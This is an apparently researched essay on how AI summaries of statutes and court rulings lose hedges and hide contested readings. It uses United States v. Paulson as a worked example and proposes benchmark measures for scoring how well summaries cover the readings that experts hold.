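| Model | Prompt | Findings still in the summary | Of those, same level of certainty | Of those, turned into plain assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Task only | 55% | 43% | 42% |
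| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With rules | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Task only | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With rules | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Task only | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | With rules | 59% | 56% | 29% |

Most of the errors overstated how certain the findings were. Models added hedging to only about 2% of the findings they kept, and made another 4% to 6% sound somewhat more certain without asserting them outright.

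The fourth column covers only findings that reached the summary. Multiplying it by the third gives the share of all marked expressions that survived with their original certainty, which was about 23% under the plain prompt and between 33% and 42% with the rules. Much of that loss is legitimate, because a summary has to leave things out. But omitting a reading from a legal summary hides it just as completely as stating the other reading too firmly.

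These figures need some caution even within medicine. About a third of the marked expressions are plain negations, so the results are not only about doubt. Two reviewers who checked a sample of the program's work found 82% of the pairs correct. The models were small or inexpensive ones from 2025, and the strongest current models may do better.

The models did worse when rewriting for patients than when summarizing for clinicians. They preserved the original level of certainty for 34% to 39% of the findings they kept, and the rules raised this only to between 43% and 48%. Plain-language summaries of statutes may have the same problem, and their readers are the least able to notice a missing qualifier.

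Models can often recognize doubt when asked about it directly. Given a short snippet and definitions of the five levels, Gemini chose the right level 78% of the time, though it was weakest on "possible". Du and colleagues suspect that models recognize the cues but give them less priority than brevity and fluency. If so, a separate check after drafting should catch some of the doubt that the draft loses.

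### Claims that grow broader

A summary can also overstate a source that contains no hedge like "possible". In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader, and each has a close counterpart in law. The examples in this table are invented.

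| Change | In science | In law |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity disappears | "Most patients improved" becomes "patients improve" | "Most appeals courts reject this reading" becomes "courts reject this reading" |
| The past becomes the present | "The drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain" | "The court held this trustee liable" becomes "trustees are liable" |
| A description becomes advice | "Patients benefited" becomes "doctors should prescribe it" | "One court allowed the deduction" becomes "claim the deduction" |

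Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary of each, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries had one, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Across the whole study, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

For full articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so shortening a text doesn't have to broaden its claims.

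Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies led to more broad conclusions overall. DeepSeek went from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31 to 24. Du and colleagues' rules, which named the error, helped every model they tried. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it favors telling a model exactly what not to do, such as "Do not state a reading as settled if the table marks it as contested." Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 also lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

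Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generics in science communication* that readers interpret unquantified statements differently. "Courts reject this reading" could mean that all courts do or that most do, and a lawyer in a circuit that accepts the reading needs to know which.

### The nearest legal evidence

In the closest legal study, *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 simplified 297 French-language passages from Canadian insurance forms, and five law students rated how well each version preserved the legal meaning. Preserving the legal meaning meant conveying the details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Even an ordinary synonym can change the legal meaning. In Quebec law, a "vehicle" can run on human power and an "automobile" cannot, so replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" could extend a clause about cars to bicycles.

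The five students' agreement score was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two were much stricter than the others, and all five saw the passages without the rest of the policy. So one person's opinion that a summary has kept the legal meaning is weak evidence that it has.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests built on Korean court decisions, includes examples of models approving faulty summaries. The Supreme Court of Korea had treated a mortgage contract as void because one party could not understand it. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave this holding but left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. GPT-4o accepted a summary that added an argument that treating the contract as void was better than treating it as voidable, a judgment the Court had not made. These examples don't show how common such mistakes are, but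 they are a reason not to let a model give the final approval.

Someone could build a legal version of Du and colleagues' benchmark from existing collections of legislation with human-written summaries, but experts would first have to mark the contested passages. Akter and colleagues list large collections of this kind, including BillSum, which has more than 23,000 American bills, and EUR-Lex-Sum, which covers EU acts in 24 languages.

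A doctor writes "possible" in a medical record, but a legislature doesn't write "possibly" next to a phrase that judges will later dispute. A model given only the statute therefore has no hedge to preserve, however careful its instructions are. Whoever writes the instructions has to describe the disagreement as well as provide the text.

### Deciding what to report before writing any prose

One way to supply it is to settle the content first and have the model only put it into words. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, built a pipeline of this kind for film reviews and tested it on 914 films, with 94 reviews each on average. It has three stages:

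1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked the plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall result.
2. A formula merges the critics' verdicts into a single set of verdicts for the film. No language model takes part in this stage.
3. A model turns each merged verdict into a sentence and then combines the sentences into a short paragraph.

The researchers compared this with asking a model to combine the reviews in one step. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 0 to 10 on criteria that included how clearly each one expressed the critics' disagreements.

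| Model writing the summary | Score for showing disagreement, one step | Score for showing disagreement, merged verdicts first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging helped the weaker models. In one example, both Llama models had responded to the reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. The Qwen models' results changed little, and GPT-5 did worse with merging.

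The formula may explain GPT-5's result. It picks the set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from the critics' own. Suppose 60 critics liked a script and 34 didn't. The verdict "good" is at distance 34, because it conflicts with 34 critics, and "bad" is at distance 60, so the formula picks "good". Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting, but for yes-or-no verdicts on one aspect at a time it gives the same answer as a majority vote. The formula keeps both verdicts only in an exact tie. Otherwise, the model that writes the paragraph gets no information about the critics in the minority. The paragraph can still contrast different aspects, such as strong acting and slow pacing, but a model as capable as GPT-5 could already report the split among the critics from the reviews themselves.

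In law, this second stage would remove the information the summary needs. Nine federal appeals courts have rejected the government's reading on immigration detention and two have accepted it, but merging their views would leave only a statement that the reading is wrong. Averaging the two readings wouldn't work either, because a detainee either has a right to a bond hearing or doesn't. The second stage also counts critics equally, while a single Supreme Court decision outweighs any number of trial court decisions. Giving higher courts more votes would fix the weights but still leave out the losing side.

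The stages are worth keeping separate. A legal version would replace the formula with the writer's list of readings, with a separate row for the losing side's reading. The model would then write the summary from rows a person had already checked. Nobody has tested this on statutes, and the film results suggest it would help weak models more than strong ones.

### A drafting procedure

The procedure has four steps:

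1. **Make the table of readings.** Mark the rows that the summary has to mention and the form it should take (one reading, a flag or a ranking).
2. **Draft from the table and the passage together.** Tell the model to attribute each reading, to keep contested readings contested and to add no advice.
3. **Compare every modal verb and qualifier with the source.** Modal verbs include "must", "may", "shall", "can" and "would". Qualifiers include "only", "most", "certain", "unless", amounts, dates and places.
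4. **Repair.** Change only the faulty words, then repeat the comparison, because a repair can introduce a new error.

The instruction in the second step should fit the state of the dispute. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a model condense the appeals they studied, they also told it not to hint at how the court had ruled. That instruction works for an undecided question, but after a ruling it would hide the outcome, which is what the reader most needs to know.

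The comparison has to run in both directions, from source to draft to find qualifiers the draft has lost, and from draft to source to find qualifiers the model invented. Lost qualifiers deserve particular attention because *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-generated text used fewer modals of obligation than contemporary human writing in every comparison it made.

Using a model to judge what modal verbs mean is risky. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), GPT-4o classed 6% of one set of sentences as expressing an obligation, and 99% after the researchers added words such as "must", so it was responding largely to the added words. An ordinary text search can find all the modal verbs, and a person can then decide whether each one matches the source.

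### The two readings in *United States v. Paulson*

Allen Paulson died on July 19, 2000, leaving an estate worth about $193 million, nearly all of it in a living trust. His heirs divided the assets over the following years, but more than $10 million in estate tax, interest and penalties remained unpaid. In 2015 the government sued several of them under 26 U.S.C. 6324(a)(2), which makes certain people, including trustees and beneficiaries, personally liable for estate tax that isn't paid when due. It applies to anyone on its list "who receives, or has on the date of the decedent's death, property" of particular kinds.

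The dispute is whether "on the date of the decedent's death" modifies only "has" or also "receives". The table follows *United States v. James D. Paulson et al* (2023), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states.

| Reading | Main arguments | Who holds or held it | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date goes only with "has". Receiving the property later can also make someone liable. | A comma separates "receives" from the date. The provision covers property, such as annuities, that people often receive later. | The government; two of the three judges (2023) | Binding in the Ninth Circuit |
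| The date goes with both verbs. Only people who received or had the property on that date are liable. | Otherwise someone could owe more than the property was worth when it arrived. Congress amended the section in 1966 and left the wording alone, after the Tax Court had read it this way. | Judge Ikuta, dissenting (2023); the Tax Court, on an earlier version (1959); a federal trial court in Utah (2013) | Rejected in the Ninth Circuit, open elsewhere |

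The courts favor the second reading two to one, but a summary that reported only the majority's reading would misstate the law in California. A model working from the statute alone might make the same mistake, since GPT-4 Turbo's answers overwhelmingly favored the second reading in Scher's test.

The majority also limited the damage the dissent feared by holding that nobody's liability can exceed the property's value at the owner's death or its value when that person received it. Judge Ikuta doubted that this limit would last, because the government could change its position in a later case.

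Lawyers already have a compact way to state such a dispute. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2024) opens with a one-sentence question about whether the phrase modifies only "has", as the appeals court held, or also "receives", as the heirs contended. Although the brief was written for one side, the question attributes each reading to its supporter.

The heirs' petitions show how wording can slant the same question. In SCOTUSblog's *Pickens v. United States* (2024), the question is only whether the phrase applies to both verbs. The version in SCOTUSblog's *Paulson v. United States* (2024) adds that people might be liable "in amounts which could potentially exceed the current value" of the property, which is the dissent's main argument. A summary can report that argument but should attribute it to the dissent.

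### Repairing a draft

Suppose a model produces this draft:

> Heirs must pay any overdue estate tax on property they inherit, whenever they receive it. The Ninth Circuit confirmed this in 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed. Some heirs argued that only property received at death counts. Heirs never owe more than the property is worth.

It reads well and even mentions the other side. The comparison still finds a problem in every sentence.

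| Draft | Source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "must pay any overdue estate tax" | Liability has a limit based on the property's value | "can" be liable, with the limit |
| "property they inherit" | Only the kinds of property covered by sections 2034 to 2042 | "certain property", with an example |
| "confirmed this" | Two judges adopted a reading that earlier courts had rejected | "held, two to one" |
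| "the Supreme Court agreed" | The Court declined to hear the case, which is not a ruling on the question | "declined review" |
| "Some heirs argued" | A judge and two earlier courts also took this view | Name the dissent and the Tax Court |
| "received at death" | "on the date of the decedent's death" | Give the date, because "at death" could mean any inheritance |
| "never owe more than the property is worth" | The lower of two values, according to the majority | Attribute the limit and give both values |

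The repaired summary has exactly 100 words:

> Section 6324(a)(2) can make people who receive certain property, such as living-trust assets, personally liable for overdue federal estate tax. Judges disagree about whether this covers property received after the date of death. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held, two to one, that it does, and capped liability at the property's value at death or receipt, whichever is lower. The dissenting judge, like the Tax Court in 1959, would limit liability to people who received or had the property on the date of death. The Supreme Court declined review in March 2024. The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in that circuit.

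### Cutting it to 35 words

A shorter version has to give up about two thirds of this:

> In the Ninth Circuit, people who receive certain property after the date of death can owe overdue estate tax. A dissenting judge would limit this liability to people who receive the property on that date, and courts elsewhere could agree with her.

| Element | 100 words | 35 words |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings | Yes | Yes |
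| Which reading binds, and where | Yes | Yes |
| "Can" and "certain" | Yes | Yes |
| The date that the dispute is about | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on liability | Yes | No |
| The Tax Court's decision | Yes | No |
| The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case | Yes | No |

A short version must keep the first four rows. Without the second reading, the summary would present a contested point as settled. If it didn't name the Ninth Circuit, readers in Texas would think the ruling bound their courts. If it changed "can" to "must", it would imply that every recipient owes the tax. The history can be cut first, because it doesn't change what the two readings are.

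The limit on liability is the hardest detail to cut. Someone who has just received a house from a trust may care more about it than about the dissent, so a 45-word summary for that reader should still include it.

Human writers also omit dissents and limits on a ruling. GiftLaw Pro, a tax information service that republished the Ninth Circuit's opinion, introduces it with a case citation and a 32-word summary. According to that summary, heirs who did not receive assets immediately upon a death were personally subject to paying $10 million. It omits the dissent and the limit on what each heir could owe. The court staff's much longer summary includes a paragraph on Judge Ikuta's dissent.

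The second sentence of the 35-word version, which carries the disagreement, takes up 16 words. If the space allows only one sentence, the writer has to choose according to where the reader lives. For someone in the Ninth Circuit, that sentence should give the binding rule. For anyone else, it can be a flag:

> Judges disagree about whether people who receive certain property after the date of death can owe overdue estate tax.

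## Testing summaries against records of expert disagreement

Checking a draft against its source can catch the faults in one summary, but measuring how often a model's summaries hide disputes requires many legal passages, a record of how experts read each one, and rules for scoring summaries against that record. As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to score legal summaries on the competing readings they include, so a tester would have to build one.

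### What existing tests measure

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) cites some evidence of this problem. Bignotti and Camassa showed in 2024 that GPT-4 can systematically favor particular constitutional interpretations in complex cases instead of reflecting the range of legal positions.

A summary that gave only the winning reading of a statute could do well on all the criteria in the usual tests of legal summaries, so these tests wouldn't reveal that it had left out other readings. *Thomson* (2026) compared models' summaries with reference summaries for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination (invented content). *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) asked law experts to rate summaries of Indian judgments from 1 to 5 on important information, factual consistency and fluency.

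*ARC* (2025) comes closer, because it measures how many of a document's important arguments the summary includes. Every model left some out, and coverage was harder for Canadian court opinions than for the other documents. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) adds that these omissions can be a larger problem than unfaithful statements. But counting arguments doesn't show whether the summary includes both readings. A summary of *Paulson*, the estate tax case, could include four of the majority's arguments and none of the dissent's, and score higher than one that gave the best argument on each side.

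Outside law, researchers have built tests for missing viewpoints. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes OvertonBench, which measures how many human viewpoints a model's output represents, and PluralEval, which groups the opinions in real discussions and checks which of those groups are represented in a response. A legal test could use similar methods but would need to draw on legal experts, because a crowd's opinions don't show which readings of a statute have serious support.

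### Where to find records of disagreement

| Source | What it records | Main weakness for testing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Split votes | How many judges supported each outcome | Judges can vote the same way for different reasons |
| Dissents and conflicts between courts | The competing readings and the arguments for them | They cover only litigated questions and a few interpreters |
| Unmerged annotations | Each expert's own answer to the same question | Few exist, and they include mistakes |

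Split votes are the easiest records of expert disagreement to collect in bulk. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) extracted them from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Their dataset has about 11,000 cases and 17,604 pairs of a case and an article the state allegedly violated. The judges split on only about 7% of the pairs. In about 60% of the split votes by the Court's seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented.

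Xu and colleagues then trained a model based on LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict violations, and compared its probabilities with the judges' votes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the two was 0.25 when the judges were unanimous and 0.41 when they were divided. Temperature scaling cut the model's calibration error from 0.24 to 0.03 but increased the overall average distance from 0.26 to 0.37. As with Baan and colleagues' sentence pairs, the model had a good calibration score but matched human opinion poorly.

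A vote doesn't show how a judge read the text. The European judges disagreed more when the applicant was vulnerable or the defending state ranked high on a democracy index. Xu and colleagues infer that the judges disagreed about how the rule applied to the facts. If they are right, a tester who treated every split vote as a dispute about meaning would include many cases in which the judges all read the article the same way.

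Dissents solve this problem because they state the competing reading and argue for it. They also make good material for annotation. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, three people read each court opinion together with its dissent. Every model tested agreed with these annotators more often when it was given the two texts together rather than separately. A tester who compares human and model graders should therefore give both the same material. But a two-to-one decision is a poor estimate of how the profession divides, so dissents are better for listing readings than for measuring how much support each one has.

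Annotations could provide that measurement. When several experts label the same legal texts, their separate answers show how opinion divides, but researchers usually merge them into one "gold" label by majority vote or by having another expert decide. Braun (2024), in *I beg to differ*, analyzed how the creators of legal datasets handle disagreement and found that every dataset he examined had removed all traces of it, so a tester can't recover minority readings from them. The publications often gave little information about how the creators chose the final labels.

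### Where French experts disagreed

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) kept the experts' disagreements and checked whether models made more mistakes on those cases. They studied French court decisions that apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. For example, a judge may write that a growing rent debt doesn't prove bad faith. That reasoning applies the presumption of good faith in Article 2274, but a lawyer who searches for "article 2274" will miss the decision.

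The researchers started with 182,155 decisions from first-instance civil courts. They used a retrieval model to match passages with articles and OpenAI's o3 model to classify whether each passage applied the article. They then selected 1,015 of the pairs that o3 accepted, covering 418 articles. The test is deliberately hard because o3 had wrongly accepted every selected pair in which the passage doesn't apply the article.

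Three of the researchers, all trained in French civil law, annotated the pairs. Two of them labeled every pair independently and agreed on 66.6%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, since one answered "yes" to about half the pairs and the other to 67%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The third decided the 339 disputed pairs and chose "no" for 314.

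The researchers' best system, an ensemble of four models, reached an F1 score of 0.70. It wrongly answered "yes" on 66 pairs, and experts had disputed 45 of these, about two-thirds. That share overstates the effect of expert disagreement because disputed pairs made up 56% of all pairs whose final label was "no", so it is fairer to compare the error rates for disputed and undisputed pairs.

| Pairs with the final label "no" | Number | Wrong "yes" answers | Error rate |
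|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts had said "no" | 251 | 21 | 8.4% |
| The two experts had disagreed | 314 | 45 | 14.3% |

Like the ensemble, seven of the nine individual classifiers had significantly higher error rates on the disputed pairs. The ensemble's calibration error was 0.30 on disputed pairs and 0.15 on the others, so its confidence was less reliable where the experts disagreed.

In one disputed pair, a court called a copy of a loan offer "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in Article 1361. One expert thought the court was applying that article. The other two thought it was not, because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof. The ensemble output "yes" with a confidence of 0.87.

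By the final label, that answer was an error, but one of the three experts gave it too. The same is true of all 45 wrong answers on disputed pairs, because a pair is disputed only if one of the first two experts said "yes". Some of the extra calibration error may also come from scoring confidence against a single label. Even so, a confidence of 0.87 is far too high for an answer that one expert in three accepted.

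The study tested citation detection, not summary writing, so it doesn't show how often summaries leave out a reading. It does show that testers should report results on disputed and undisputed passages separately, because an overall score of 0.70 doesn't reveal the difference between them.

The experts who defined the disputes in this study also produced the final labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a way to separate these roles when three people have labeled each text. Two people's labels determine whether the text is clear or ambiguous, and the third person's label becomes the benchmark for the model. The researchers repeat this with each person in the third role and average the results. Models still agreed with people much less on the ambiguous texts. The tester can also measure how often one expert agrees with another on the same texts, which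 gives a realistic target for the model.

### Separating disagreement from mistakes

Experts sometimes give different answers because one misread the question or lost concentration. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, tried to separate such mistakes from genuine disagreement. Eight law students, in groups of two or three, labeled 200 provisions of EU law after more than ten rounds of training. For instance, they marked whether a clause contained an obligation, a prohibition or a power to impose rules on others.

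The researchers then told the students where they had disagreed, but not what the others had answered, and let them reconsider. Agreement on prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that much of the disagreement was probably error. Agreement on powers rose only from 0.25 to 0.35. The sentence "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" can be hard to classify because it may impose an obligation, grant a power, or do both.

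Finally, one of the researchers acted as an arbiter and corrected the remaining conflicts. Agreement rose to 0.98 on prohibitions and 0.64 on powers. Van Dijck and colleagues found these figures suspiciously high and concluded that the arbiter had probably imposed his own interpretation while correcting mistakes, which would have removed genuine disagreement from the data.

Some students also changed their answers when they labeled 20 of the provisions again. One student's two sets of labels for "if-then" statements agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because this student had agreed well with the others on the same task. The researchers think the students often found more than one answer justified.

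Each expert should answer alone and give a short reason, then reconsider the passages they disagreed on, still without seeing the other answers. A reason that relies on a repealed provision suggests a mistake, while one that relies on a dissent or a canon of construction suggests a legitimate interpretation. The tester should keep both the first and the revised answers, and shouldn't ask an arbiter to decide which expert is right.

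Clear instructions also reduce mistakes. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) refined their guidelines on more than 200 pilot decisions. Experts then labeled the arguments in 272 other decisions from the two Czech supreme courts. For most types of argument, the guidelines gave typical examples, borderline examples, and phrases that usually signal the type. A tester could use similar categories to record whether experts disagree about the words or about the method of interpretation.

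### What to score

Let *H* be the set of readings that the experts hold and *M* the set that the summary reports. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two formulas that fit this case:

Coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

Validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|

Coverage is the share of the experts' readings that appear in the summary. Validity is the share of the summary's readings that at least one expert holds. A tester needs both, because a model could raise its coverage by listing every reading it can generate.

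Measuring validity can't reveal every invented dispute, because some experts may still hold a reading that a court has rejected. The *invented-dispute rate* is the share of settled passages that a model's summaries present as currently disputed. If the summaries present six of 40 settled passages this way, the rate is 15%.

*Attribution accuracy* is the share of correct statements among those that link a reading to a court, agency or scholar. The faulty draft about *Paulson* in the previous section made three such statements. It correctly attributed readings to the Ninth Circuit and some heirs, but wrongly said the Supreme Court had agreed with the Ninth Circuit, so its accuracy is two out of three. A summary can avoid attribution errors by naming nobody, so the tester should also count how many readings have a named supporter.

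The last measure applies when a summary gives the share of experts behind each reading. If *p*ᵢ is the summary's share for reading *i* and *q*ᵢ is the experts' share, the *total variation distance* is

½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Xu and colleagues used this distance for judges' votes. It is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

### A worked example

Suppose five experts read a passage, and three choose reading A, one chooses B and one chooses C. The shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. A summary reports that 60% of experts favor A and 40% favor B. It covers two of the three readings, and both are valid. Its shares differ from the experts' by 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.2.

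The table compares this summary with four others. Reading D is one that no expert holds.

| Shares in the summary | Coverage | Validity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.2 |
| A 60%, B 20%, D 20% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 |
| A, B and C one third each | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.27 |
| A 100% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.4 |

No single column is enough to judge these summaries. The summary that invents D has the same distance and coverage as the one that only omits C. The summary that treats all three readings as equally popular has perfect coverage and validity, but a greater distance than the one that only omits C. A tester who averaged the scores would have to decide whether false balance is worse than a missing reading. The answer depends on the reader, so it is better to report the scores separately.

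The distance applies only when a summary gives the share of experts who support each reading. If the summary instead gives a 60% chance that a court will adopt A, the tester should wait for rulings and score the forecast with a measure such as the Brier score. If the summary lists the readings without numbers, the tester can't calculate a distance. Treating an unranked list as a claim of equal support would penalize the writer for a claim they didn't make.

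Five experts are also too few for a precise result. If one expert moved from C to B, the split would be three to two and the distance of the example summary would fall from 0.2 to 0. Even if 20% of the profession held C, about a third of random panels of five would include nobody who did (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A summary that correctly reported C would then lose validity. The list of valid readings should therefore come from the legal record as well as the panel, and the tester should use the panel mainly to estimate the share of experts who hold each reading.

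The tester also has to decide when a summary has covered a reading. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model grader that can add half a point for a statement that a summary only partly covers. In law, stating only part of a reading can change its meaning, as with the phrase "at death" in the faulty draft about *Paulson*.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by models with reviews by people. It found that the models covered the individual aspects people discussed much better than the combinations of aspects that formed a person's overall perspective. A legal grader should therefore give full credit only if the summary conveys what the reading would require or allow, not if it only mentions the topic, and should record partial coverage separately.

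### Experts who accept more than one reading

The 3–1–1 split comes from asking each expert for one reading, so an expert who finds both A and B reasonable still has to choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *forced choice* and compares it with asking for a *response set*, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable.

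Suppose the three experts who chose A also find B reasonable, while the other two each accept only the reading they chose. With response sets, four of the five experts accept B, three accept A and one accepts C. The forced choice made B look no stronger than C, although more experts accept B than any other reading.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the loss of information with a formula:

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

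Here *θ* gives the share of raters who hold each response set when they answer carefully. *E* describes mistakes, *F* describes how raters with several acceptable answers pick one, and *O* is the set of shares the tester sees. If 40% of raters accept only "yes" and the other 60% accept both "yes" and "no", the tester could see anything from 40% to 100% "yes" without any difference in the raters' opinions, depending on how that 60% choose.

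The tester can ask each expert both which readings are reasonable and which one is best. Answers to the first question help identify the readings a summary should cover. Answers to the second show what share of experts prefers each reading, and these shares add up to 100%, as the distance measure requires.

### Include settled passages

Court decisions overrepresent close questions. When the law clearly favors one side, the other side has a reason to settle or give up, so many easy disputes never reach a judge. Choosing only split decisions skews the sample further toward close questions. The French benchmark has a similar limit, because the researchers selected pairs that were hard to judge. Its experts disputed a third of the pairs, but this doesn't mean that lawyers dispute a third of what French courts write.

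A test of only contested passages would reward a model that flags everything. Suppose a model flags every contested passage and 10% of the settled ones. On a test with 50 passages of each kind, it would produce 55 flags, five of them wrong. In a regulation with 100 passages, only five of which are contested, it would produce about 15 flags, about ten of them wrong.

The settled passages should include some that look doubtful. The tax on wages is too easy an example, since nobody with legal training thinks it is contested. Better choices are questions that divided judges until a higher court settled them, such as whether the emergency powers statute allows tariffs. Plain provisions worded like a disputed one can also be included. If possible, the tester should also report results for a random sample of passages from whole statutes, which shows how a model will perform in ordinary use.

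### Reference summaries with only one reading

Many tests compare a model's summary with one written by a person. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) explains why the usual automatic scores, ROUGE and BLEU, work badly for legal text. They count matching words, so they can fail to credit a correct paraphrase or detect a factual error. Changing "may" to "must" alters only one word and would barely lower such a score.

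Newer methods check meaning, but most still depend on the reference. One method described in the same work has a language model write questions about a case and compare the answers in the two summaries. If the reference leaves out the dissent, the questions may not cover it.

The reference text used to score a summary can favor one side's view. *CourtPressGER* (2025) pairs German court decisions with their press releases. The releases are useful for learning how to explain a ruling to the public, but their purpose is to report what the court decided. A summary that also described the reading the court rejected might match them less well.

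Tests that use legal questions have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) introduces 1,042 expert-validated questions. Each open-ended question describes a legal problem and has an expert reference answer that ends with a conclusion. A reference answer like this works for settled law, but on a contested point a grader could mark down an answer for reaching a different conclusion that other experts would defend.

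A table of readings is a better answer key than a reference summary. Two summaries that differ in wording, order and length can both receive full marks, and the table can include readings that a single writer would have forgotten.

### Rulings the model already knows

A model's training data may include the outcome of a decided case. Its summary may then shorten or omit the losing reading, even when the tester asks for the dispute as it stood before the ruling, and the model would do worse than on a live dispute. Training data can also make a model do better on the test than on new texts. It may list every reading of a famous case because it was trained on hundreds of articles about it, then identify none in a new statute. Xu and colleagues mention this kind of contamination among their reasons for not testing large language models on their court data.

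Changing the parties' names, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did, offers some protection, but a model can still recognize a well-known dispute from its facts. Disputes that arose after the model's training data ends are safer, provided the tester blocks or date-limits the model's search tools so that it can't find the later ruling.

Every item in the test needs a date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions from decided Thai cases, reports that half of the 156,650 decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed. Models scored lower when they read the current text of a changed law instead of the version in force on the day of the decision. The researchers conclude that a legal benchmark must record each question's date and grade answers against the law in force on that date.

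The same applies to lists of readings. An answer key dated October 2026 for the immigration detention dispute should list both readings as live. Once the Supreme Court decides the question, the tester can keep this item as a historical one by stating the date in the prompt, and add a new version in which reporting a live dispute counts as an invention.

### Using models as graders

Expert grading takes a lot of time, so testers often have a language model do it instead. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers produced 1,539 scores by applying written criteria to legal work. The researchers encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each score. At that limit, the scores alone would have taken about 510 hours.

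A model grader can share the summarizer's bias. If both treat reading A as obvious, the summarizer will leave out reading B and the grader will mark the summary as complete, so a high score shows only that the two models agree. This is likely when the same model does both jobs, but different models can also favor the same interpretations, as those in He and colleagues' panel did.

Testers usually check a grader by comparing its ratings with people's, but this comparison can also mislead them when raters must choose one answer. Suppose lawyers and a grader all judge that a borderline summary could reasonably pass or fail. If the lawyers tend to choose "pass" and the grader tends to choose "fail", the grader will look unreliable even though its assessment matches theirs, and a worse grader that favors "pass" will look better.

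*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., final version) reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. When the researchers checked graders by forced choice, they selected some that performed up to 31% worse than those they selected using response sets. The experiments did not test legal summaries, but whether a summary treats a reading fairly is at least as open to reasonable disagreement as the tasks they covered.

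A grader that has the table of readings needs to use less judgment. The tester can ask it narrow questions, such as whether the summary states that people who receive property after the date of death can be liable, and require it to quote the relevant sentence. A person can then check the quotations quickly. The grader shouldn't decide which readings are serious, because the experts have already done that.

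Model graders can make mistakes even on narrow questions. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that fluent writing often fools these graders. However, a model told that a summary is unfaithful can find errors it would otherwise miss. The researchers therefore have graders debate, with half starting from the position that the summary is faithful and half from the position that it isn't. In a legal test, one grader could similarly start from the position that the summary obscures an interpretation of the text.

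Koupaee and colleagues also found that a summary can itself have two meanings, only one of them faithful to the source. In their example, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, which the source doesn't support, or that she spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit. Graders should be able to answer "ambiguous", because a choice between "right" and "wrong" hides the second meaning.

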